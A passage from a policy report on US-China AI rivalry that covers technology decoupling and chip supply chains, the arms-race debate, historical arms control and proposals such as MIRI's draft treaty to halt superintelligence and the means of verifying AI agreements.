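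This argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead to be careful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, doubts that it will and blames much of the haste on the belief in a race. Governments and companies that believe in the race drop safety rules to go faster. They assume that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that speed brings more security than oversight does. In 2025 Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. American models were ahead at the time, but the lead had not made the ban's supporters more willing to accept rules.

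The Cairo Review likewise calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. It cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes." Amodei later became a prominent supporter of chip controls and of an American lead. He may have helped create the race, or he may have concluded that it was coming anyway and that the United States should win it.

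Abiri's case also has a weakness. It relies on evidence that AI capabilities spread within months, but if they do, rivals will stay closely matched even if everyone stops talking about a race. Commercial competition among American companies would continue too.

As the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek approached the frontier in 2026, Z.ai delayed a release and DeepSeek wrote conditions for future ones. This is limited evidence that closeness alone does not make developers careless, since neither company has given up much so far. DeepSeek's policy will face a real test when the company has a frontier model that it could sell or publish at once but its own rules require it to wait.

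## A permanent split into two technology systems

After a permanent split, each country could lose all access to the other's technology stack and still build, run and improve AI. A sudden cut-off would therefore do little harm, which distinguishes a split from milder kinds of separation. Tariffs and other trade friction make foreign goods more expensive, but companies keep using them. "De-risking" means reducing reliance on a rival for a few critical goods while leaving other trade alone. Companies can also compete fiercely within one shared system. For example, TSMC manufactures the rival AI chips that Google and Nvidia design.

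### How separate each layer is

At the end of 2026 the two stacks were separating at very different speeds.

| Layer | Separation in late 2026 | What would make it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Partial, and least in lithography | Chinese factories make advanced chips in volume with Chinese lithography machines |
| Chips | About half of the Chinese market | China makes enough good chips to train and run its own frontier models |
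| Programming software | Early | Developers write their fastest code for Chinese chips first |
| Models | Low | Washington bans Chinese open-weight models, or Chinese companies stop publishing them |
| Cloud services | Growing, by law | Chinese developers move their foreign computing to data centres with Chinese chips |
| Standards | Low | Each country adopts formats that the other's chips cannot run |

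Chinese-made equipment accounted for about 35% of the tools installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. The share is higher for etching, which carves the circuit into the wafer, and lower for lithography. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output of deep ultraviolet lithography machines at five a year, against 130 for ASML. The first home-grown immersion models, which sharpen the pattern by putting water between the lens and the wafer, were only approaching limited commercial use in July, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*.

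Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, says more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of dependence, because losing the supply of one irreplaceable foreign part is enough to stop a machine. Chinese EUV machines are further off. A start-up showed an EUV light source in October with an output of 15 watts, while volume production needs about 250 watts or more. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says the light source is three to five years from mass production. People close to the separate government-backed EUV project consider 2030 a more realistic date for working chips than the official target of 2028, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered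 an EUV machine*.

Nvidia no longer dominates China's AI chip market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it had about 95% of that market before the controls. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares for the first half of 2026, using figures from the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that the brokerage Bernstein had forecast a fall in Nvidia's share to about 8% for the whole year. If Bernstein was counting chips, the forecast was far too low. Nvidia's first-half shipments alone would exceed 8% of the year's total unless the market reached about 8.5 million chips, and it took only about 2 million in those six months.

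Market share also overstates China's independence at the frontier. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Chinese suppliers lead in total sales but not in the most demanding work.

Software helps explain Nvidia's hold on AI training. Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and runs each operation with a small program tuned to the chip. On Nvidia's chips, those programs come from CUDA, the company's own platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how more CUDA users attract more developers, who write more tuned code, which attracts more users. CUDA has a head start of about two decades.

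Huawei has made its CANN software open source and offers a plug-in that runs standard PyTorch code on its Ascend chips. Ordinary programs can therefore be moved to Ascend fairly easily, but code written for a particular chip cannot. For example, DeepSeek's method of managing traffic between H800 chips could not be used directly on Ascend chips. According to Uko (2026), *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, the two companies published tools in October for writing such low-level code on Ascend chips.

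Huawei says that CANN's open-source community has more than 5,200 monthly active users, that most of its developers work outside Huawei, and that developers have completed the main training of more than 40 models on Ascend. These figures, from 财联社's Chinese financial news report *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026), don't show how many of those models were near the frontier. Bruegel says Chinese developers still report serious problems with CANN, though the article it cites dates from September 2024.

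Models are much less separate, because American developers can download Chinese ones. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in the two countries use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, but that American patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal and political caution keeps companies from disclosing their use. In one case that became public, the American company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Washington could force a separation by restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States, which *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists among the questions facing US policymakers.

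The November rule on overseas data centres limits Chinese customers' use of American chips abroad, which is pushing cloud services towards separate American and Chinese systems. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Huawei began selling foreign customers access to clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei had announced the date in September, so the launch was not a response to the rule, but it could give Chinese companies an alternative to rented Nvidia chips if Huawei can supply enough.

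The two countries still share most technical standards. Huawei and Nvidia both belong to the foundation that governs PyTorch. Huawei also supports ONNX, an open file format that lets a model trained on one company's chips run on another's, as ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains. But Huawei connects its chips with its own system, Lingqu, while Nvidia uses NVLink, so a developer cannot simply combine the two companies' chips in one tightly linked cluster.

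A complete split would also require the United States to replace Chinese rare earths. If China became self-sufficient in AI first, it would keep its leverage after the United States had lost most of its own.

### How separation becomes hard to reverse

Beijing spent decades pressing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, with disappointing results, because foreign products were better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that export controls succeeded where that pressure had failed because they gave customers reason to fear for their supplies. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market. A former employee of Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, said factories such as SMIC's "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice.

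The controls explain only part of the increase. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters story, describes an unpublished Chinese rule that at least half the equipment in new production capacity must be Chinese. The rule applies even where foreign tools can still be bought, though officials relax it for advanced production lines. American controls and Chinese protection therefore both limit foreign equipment sales in China.

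Toolmakers can use the extra sales to improve their products. Naura's revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2025, to 16 billion yuan. It had recently put its etching tools to work on 14-nanometre chips, and by the end of the year it was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. It had also learned to make replacements for the worn devices that hold wafers in place in Lam Research's machines, which the American company could no longer service.

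As Chinese chips spread, developers have more reason to write software for them. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, with support for the Ascend 950. DeepSeek says each Ascend card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. That is more than twice the hourly cost of renting a B300 in late November. The figure is DeepSeek's own and measures revenue rather than profit, but it suggests that Chinese chips can support a real business.

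Once a company has rewritten its code and retrained its staff, going back to American chips costs money. Suppose American chips would save it b a year, and switching would cost C once. Suppose also that Washington has a probability p of cutting off supplies in any year, which would cost the company L. The time it needs to recover the cost of switching is roughly

years = C / (b − pL)

In an illustrative case, a company would save $30 million a year by switching systems, but the switch would cost $40 million and a later cut-off would cost $150 million. If the risk of a cut-off is 5% a year, the company recovers the switching cost in about 21 months. If the risk is 20%, the expected loss cancels the whole saving, and the company never recovers it. Halving the switching cost would shorten the wait to 11 months in the first case but make no difference in the second. Distrust could therefore keep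 the systems apart even if moving code between them became almost free.

The process could still stall, because revenue doesn't guarantee a working EUV machine and suppliers with captive customers may improve slowly. The split is also not yet permanent. Many Chinese companies would buy more H200s if Beijing let them, so the split still depends heavily on government limits, which lock-in would later have to replace.

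### What still connects the two systems

The same software makes it easier to switch away from Nvidia's chips and back again. DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, as do DeepSeek's models. A developer that maintains code for both can switch whenever prices or politics change. But this takes extra work, and a company confident of its supply of Chinese chips might eventually drop the Nvidia version.

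The controls may even have strengthened one connection between the two systems, the sharing of open models. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied, or forked, public code for language models. Around major US policy events, the average repository associated with China gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, compared with 0.012 for one associated with the United States. The increase for repositories associated with China is small, about one more fork every seven weeks, and the timing does not prove that the policies caused it. But it fits the idea that developers who fear losing access to foreign technology turn to open models that nobody can take away. Developers elsewhere can then use those models too.

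Chinese companies also want better hardware than domestic suppliers can provide in sufficient numbers. The smuggling cases and Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe are signs of that demand.

The US government does not describe a split as its goal, but it could still cause one in AI while opposing a general break with China. After trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said neither side wanted to decouple, or end their economic dependence on each other. But he made an exception for strategic goods and said the United States would keep reducing its vulnerabilities in semiconductors.

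### The contest for third countries

Most countries cannot build a whole AI stack and will have to import much of it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that include chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can help finance them. The aim is to make American technology the standard choice abroad before Chinese companies can offer a full alternative.

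China's strongest offer so far is its open-weight models, which a government can run on its own machines without anyone's permission. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models derived from them. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download a model thousands of times. Graylin expects Chinese companies to offer complete stacks abroad as their chips mature. For now, demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply, so every Ascend chip Huawei installs abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese developers.

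In July 2026 Beijing launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026) says in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China has presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than leave a few American companies in charge. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models helped China's case because it cut off allied users along with everyone else. But a country's membership is weak evidence of whose technology it will buy.

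Malaysia has tried to avoid choosing between the American and Chinese systems. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, alongside a DeepSeek model. Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export law, since Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The day after the announcement, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei. The trade ministry then said the government had neither developed nor endorsed the project. In July Malaysia began requiring permits for the export of American AI chips, which helped Washington combat smuggling.

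Yet Malaysia continued to host Chinese companies, including Alibaba, in data centres with Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule makes that harder by requiring licences. Malaysia can still host both systems, but the chips in each data centre may determine which customers it can serve.

Other countries may instead combine layers from both systems. In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Ten months later, Global Times reported that a Saudi firm had launched a language model based on a Chinese one. If many countries did this, both superpowers would have foreign customers with a reason to keep standards compatible, even if they stopped trading AI technology with each other.

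### What a split would mean for security

The United States would have little left to threaten China with. Graylin warns that as the two systems separate, Washington will have less leverage in future negotiations. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that hoping to keep China dependent for ever was unrealistic. Using leverage also weakens it, because each cut-off gives the other side a reason to find another supplier. If Rasser is right, Washington should consider what it can obtain with its leverage before losing it.

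Rasser accepts that an independent China would pose a greater risk of strategic surprise. American companies learn something about Chinese AI from what their customers order and from the machines they service, and they would lose that information. Published models are another source. US and British testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking ability because they had access to the model. A split in hardware would not end such tests, but they could end if Chinese companies decided to keep their best models closed.

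Separate systems could also produce separate safety standards. If each country's developers used different tests, neither government could easily judge the other's claims that a model was safe. That has not happened yet, and DeepSeek's December policy covers much the same dangers that American companies worry about. The pressure to cut corners on safety would probably continue after a split, because companies would still compete at home and for foreign customers. Chinese companies would also have a commercial reason to publish powerful models, since a popular free model can attract users to Chinese chips, and publishing those models could help dangerous capabilities spread.

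On the other hand, a sudden cut-off from foreign AI would do less harm after a split. A hospital or power company that depends on foreign AI can lose it overnight, as happened to users of Anthropic's models in June. A fault in one country's chips or software would also be less likely to disable systems in the other. But if an accident affected both countries, each side's engineers would know less about the other's technology.

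### Interdependence and coercion

People have long argued that trade restrains war because fighting destroys the gains both sides get from trade. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because economies were so interconnected. Four years later, war broke out between countries that traded heavily with each other. Angell had called war futile, not impossible, but its outbreak showed that futility might do little to deter governments in a crisis.

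Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why economic ties can invite coercion. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Advanced chipmaking is a clear example because few companies supply the essential tools. China holds a similar position in rare earths. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief that Beijing "wants to weaponize supply chains for leverage."

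The events of 2025 partly support both arguments. Each government tried to coerce the other by threatening supplies the other needed, but then both agreed to a truce, which looks like restraint. The truce also gave them time to reduce their dependence. Mutual vulnerability may therefore keep the peace for a while and still give both sides a reason to become less vulnerable.

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the two views, arguing that dependence promotes peace when a country expects trade to continue but makes war more likely when it expects to be cut off. In 1941, for example, Japan imported most of its oil from the United States. The United States stopped the supply that summer, and Japan attacked in December, before its reserves ran out. On this reasoning, the dangerous period is just before a split, when China still needs foreign technology but no longer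 expects to get it. After the split, China would have less reason to use force to secure supplies, but it would also have less to lose if a war damaged Taiwan's chip factories.

That loss of restraint may be modest. The two countries trade hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year, most of them unrelated to AI, and both have nuclear weapons. A split confined to AI would leave those reasons for caution in place. The greater risk is that one government, while still dependent on the other, mistakes an ordinary tightening of controls for the start of a complete cut-off.

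## Negotiated arms control

Two rivals can agree to limit their AI whether or not they still buy each other's chips. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) defines arms control as cooperation between potential enemies who both want to avoid an unwanted war, spend less on preparing for one, and limit the damage if it comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls this the most widely used definition.

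Disarmament, which means cutting or abolishing weapons, is narrower than arms control. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 paper, noted that arms control might not reduce armaments. Two countries could keep large arsenals and agree only to base them where they would be little use in a surprise attack. Domestic regulation is also distinct from arms control, because a government that regulates only its own companies can change the rules without consulting other countries. US export controls are one-sided, since they limit what China can buy but not what American companies can build.

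### From hotlines to a halt

Possible agreements on AI range from a telephone line to a ban on the most powerful systems.

| Agreement | What it restricts | What each side gives up | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Silence after an AI accident | Some secrecy about its failures | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Human decision over major military action | Letting AI launch nuclear weapons or start a major attack | Some speed in a crisis | Less risk of war through a software error |
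| Bans on particular uses | For example, AI attacks on power grids | A means of coercion | Some protection for its own grid |
| Shared testing thresholds | Releasing or extending models that reach an agreed danger level | Freedom to release at will | Assurance that the rival's developers face the same limit |
| Caps on compute | The size of training runs | More capable models, and secrecy about data centres | A slower and cheaper race |
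| Halt to superintelligence | Training and research that could lead to it | The chance to get there first | Protection from a rival's superintelligence, or from one that nobody controls |

In September 2026 the two governments took a first step by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents, but this hardly counts as arms control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of verification or enforcement. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control is broad enough to include the channel, but either side can ignore it without penalty, so it is not a binding limit.

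In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The promise is nearly impossible to check because no government will let a rival examine its command system. It may hold anyway, since few leaders want to hand software the decision to use these weapons.

Shared testing thresholds would require more institutional capacity. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige them to slow down. Someone would then have to test models for that threat. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process."

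Sharing the tests also carries a risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Sharing safety research can also spread capability, since work on how models function internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. The two governments could reduce these risks by sharing results and methods selectively, but each would then have less reason to believe the other's results.

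### Why rivals rarely agree

Arms races are wasteful. Two countries could often agree on the balance of forces that a race would produce and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries seldom do this because of what else inspectors would see. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would remove the fear of secret cheating, but in confirming that a base holds no banned missiles, they would also learn how to attack it.

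Their model has two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the small discount on future gains, a country complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. G is the gain from succeeding rather than being punished, and S is what the two countries save by having the agreement, which is the most that one can offer the other for complying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side the expected profit.

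Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side must have at least a 44% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15%, the required chance of detection rises to 76%. The faster a technology can produce a decisive weapon, the more closely each side must watch the other.

The second condition is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better by attacking, or by building weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

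In the model, the two countries could always reach an agreement, even over a decisive weapon, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance. With perfect monitoring, a country that cheated would gain no more than it would have gained without an agreement, and until it cheated both sides would save the cost of the race. High stakes alone therefore do not rule out limits on superintelligence. The difficulty is what else inspectors would learn while checking compliance.

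Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's security, because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

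Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off is common, but this does not make it the main cause of every failure. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must first be open to a deal. Each may hold out for better terms even when both would gain from agreeing.

### Battleships, missiles and satellites

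The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. It capped the size, guns and total tonnage of their battleships, with 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. The treaty provided for no inspections, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Britain's Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits would escape notice and thought they would not matter much.

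The same powers discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, and only intrusive inspection could have shown which it was preparing to build. Britain resisted inspection because it would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. China and the United States could face the same problem with AI, since either may want to hide its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

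The 1922 treaty restrained battleship building until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s. In the meantime, the navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached two agreements in 1972 through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellite surveillance, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. One agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. The reasoning was that a country protected from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

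Both governments could sign and still compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims of negotiation (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows how the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Combining these aims makes agreement between rivals easier to imagine, but it also means each will try to limit whatever the other does best. The launcher cap did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted several to each missile.

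### What AI has in common with battleships

Like battleships, large data centres are expensive, easy to spot and dependent on parts from a few factories, in this case chips. However, CSIS has suggested that China could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter.

It is much harder to see what the chips are being used for. The same cluster can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, so AI is also like the aircraft industry of the 1920s. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma, in which governments want to restrain costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Civilian uses make up most of the AI business.

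The speed of a possible violation makes the problem worse. A battleship took years to build, which left time to notice and respond. If an agreement capped training runs at 10^24 operations, a cluster of 30,000 H200 chips could break the cap within a day. Deterring such a quick violation requires a high chance of detection, which outside observation may not provide. Inspectors would probably have to go inside data centres, which hold model weights, customers' data and sometimes military work. How far technical methods can limit what inspectors learn there is a separate question.

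Inspection procedures can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based intermediate-range missiles after dropping an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time and agreeing to narrower access. The United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

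### Chips in return for safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the export controls into an incentive through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier developers, such as risk assessments before training, protection against theft and independent tests. Only countries that met these requirements could import the most advanced chips in large quantities.

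Belfield would start with a registry in which governments give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its sales. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies. Suppliers would then document each transfer and undergo random audits. Chips made later would have features such as location checks. Governments would wait until the last phase to make access to chips depend on the agency's safeguards.

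The plan relies on the concentration of chipmaking. At many steps in the supply chain, one to three companies do the work, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so a country could not defeat the agreement by stockpiling them.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, China's objection to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. In that form, a group of countries would be denying China the chips, rather than rivals agreeing to arms control. The agency would still improve on the present controls by telling China what it had to do to get the chips. Belfield accepts that, like the NPT, it would unequally divide those who may have a technology from those who may not.

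The incentive has weakened since Belfield wrote. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington agreed to sell, so it may not concede much for permission to buy more, and it would concede nothing after a permanent split.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while leaving today's models in use.

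The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Developers have already passed the upper limit many times over. The draft estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so no signatory could repeat that training run.

Monitoring would focus mainly on chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations at the usual efficiency, so a single hidden cluster below that size would pose little threat for some time. Many hidden clusters working together would pose a greater threat, which is partly why the draft also restricts research on spreading a training run across sites.

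Those research restrictions are the most unusual part of the draft. They are needed because a compute cap weakens as methods improve, much as the 1972 launcher cap weakened when missiles gained more warheads. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would match today's 10^26 run in a little over four years. If the compute needed fell sixteenfold each year, the low end of another MIRI estimate, it would take 20 months. The draft therefore prohibits or controls work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Enforcing this would depend heavily on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem.

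The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, with other countries joining later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would decide unanimously, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run. A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, during which the others could ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Penalties would range from sanctions to cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

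Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. They also say that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI suggests reaching the treaty in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then regular disclosures about powerful systems, and finally verified limits on training.

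Less ambitious plans are meant to keep such an agreement possible without committing anyone to it. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends tracking AI hardware, developing ways to monitor chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated. A split into separate technology systems would undo that concentration, because inspectors would then also need access to Chinese factories. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises RAND's contingency plan, which is based on the premise that the United States gains by keeping open the option of future cooperation with China.

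### Objections and replies

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is an argument against pausing alone. It does not show that China would refuse an equal pause that both countries could verify, though neither government has offered one.

Supporters of a treaty reply that political will can change quickly after a crisis. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) offers some support. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. Such an opening may be brief, which is a reason to draft terms in advance.

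The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that Washington would enforce an agreement it had signed. It argues that US officials tend to overlook violations to protect negotiations, and keep complying long after the other side has stopped. War on the Rocks is more hopeful about the record, arguing that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones and that observers often misunderstand the effects of violations.

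MIRI's draft only partly addresses the concern about enforcement. It gives an accused country five days to respond and lets each side use its own intelligence services. But if the council must decide unanimously, an accused country that is a member could seemingly block a finding against itself. The other side would then have to act alone, so the real deterrent would be the threat to withdraw or retaliate.

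A country could withdraw quickly in practice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) draws on the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. A country that still had its chips could train a prohibited model long before a notice period ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the delay to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes the treaty easier to accept but also lets a country break it more easily.

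Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it. Anyone who thinks it is distant would be accepting immediate surveillance for a benefit that might never come.

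The early history of nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that plans for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles.

### Safety pressure and the spread of dangerous models

Hotlines and bans on particular uses would barely reduce the pressure to skip safety work, since a company could still gain by releasing a model first. Shared testing thresholds would help more, because if both governments stopped models at the same danger level, a developer that reported a bad result would not fall behind a foreign rival.

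A compute cap would remove the reason to rush towards a larger training run, though companies would still compete below the cap. It could also cause problems later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a timetable called Plan A, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In the paper's model, a pause benefits both countries by lowering development costs and the risk of catastrophe, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, progress could be more abrupt after 2040 than it was before the pause.

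Some safety work might spread without a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that all countries have an incentive to share methods for making AI pursue its intended goals. For much the same reason, the United States shared information during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

A cap or halt would also give Washington and Beijing a common interest in keeping advanced chips from everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to work together to restrict third countries' access to chips. This would give Pakistan and others, which already object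 to safety measures that deny them technology, more reason to object.

A halt could prevent the release of more dangerous open-weight models, but it would not remove those already in circulation. People could still adapt them using better methods and small, uninspected clusters.

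## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

To verify a limit on AI training, each government has to establish that the other has no undeclared data centres and uses its declared ones only as it says. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a government trying to cheat will exploit the weakest part of the verification system. Perfect monitoring of declared chips is of little use if a government can build a secret data centre.

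| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Conflicts with other records | Whatever the government leaves out | Size and location of data centres | Yes |
| Tracking chips from factory to site | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began | Factory output and customers | In part |
| Site inspections | Missing, fake or extra chips | Undeclared sites, and most of what chips compute | Equipment and layout | Yes |
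| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Little from satellites, more from power records | Yes |
| Monitoring of computation | Forbidden training at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Potentially models, data and code | Pilots only |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Potentially anything staff know | Could start quickly |

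### Counting chips

Each government would first declare its data centres, the chips in them and their owners. A rival could use these declarations to choose targets for an attack, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Chinese companies with smuggled chips would have a reason not to report them, so an agreement might have to promise not to punish those companies.

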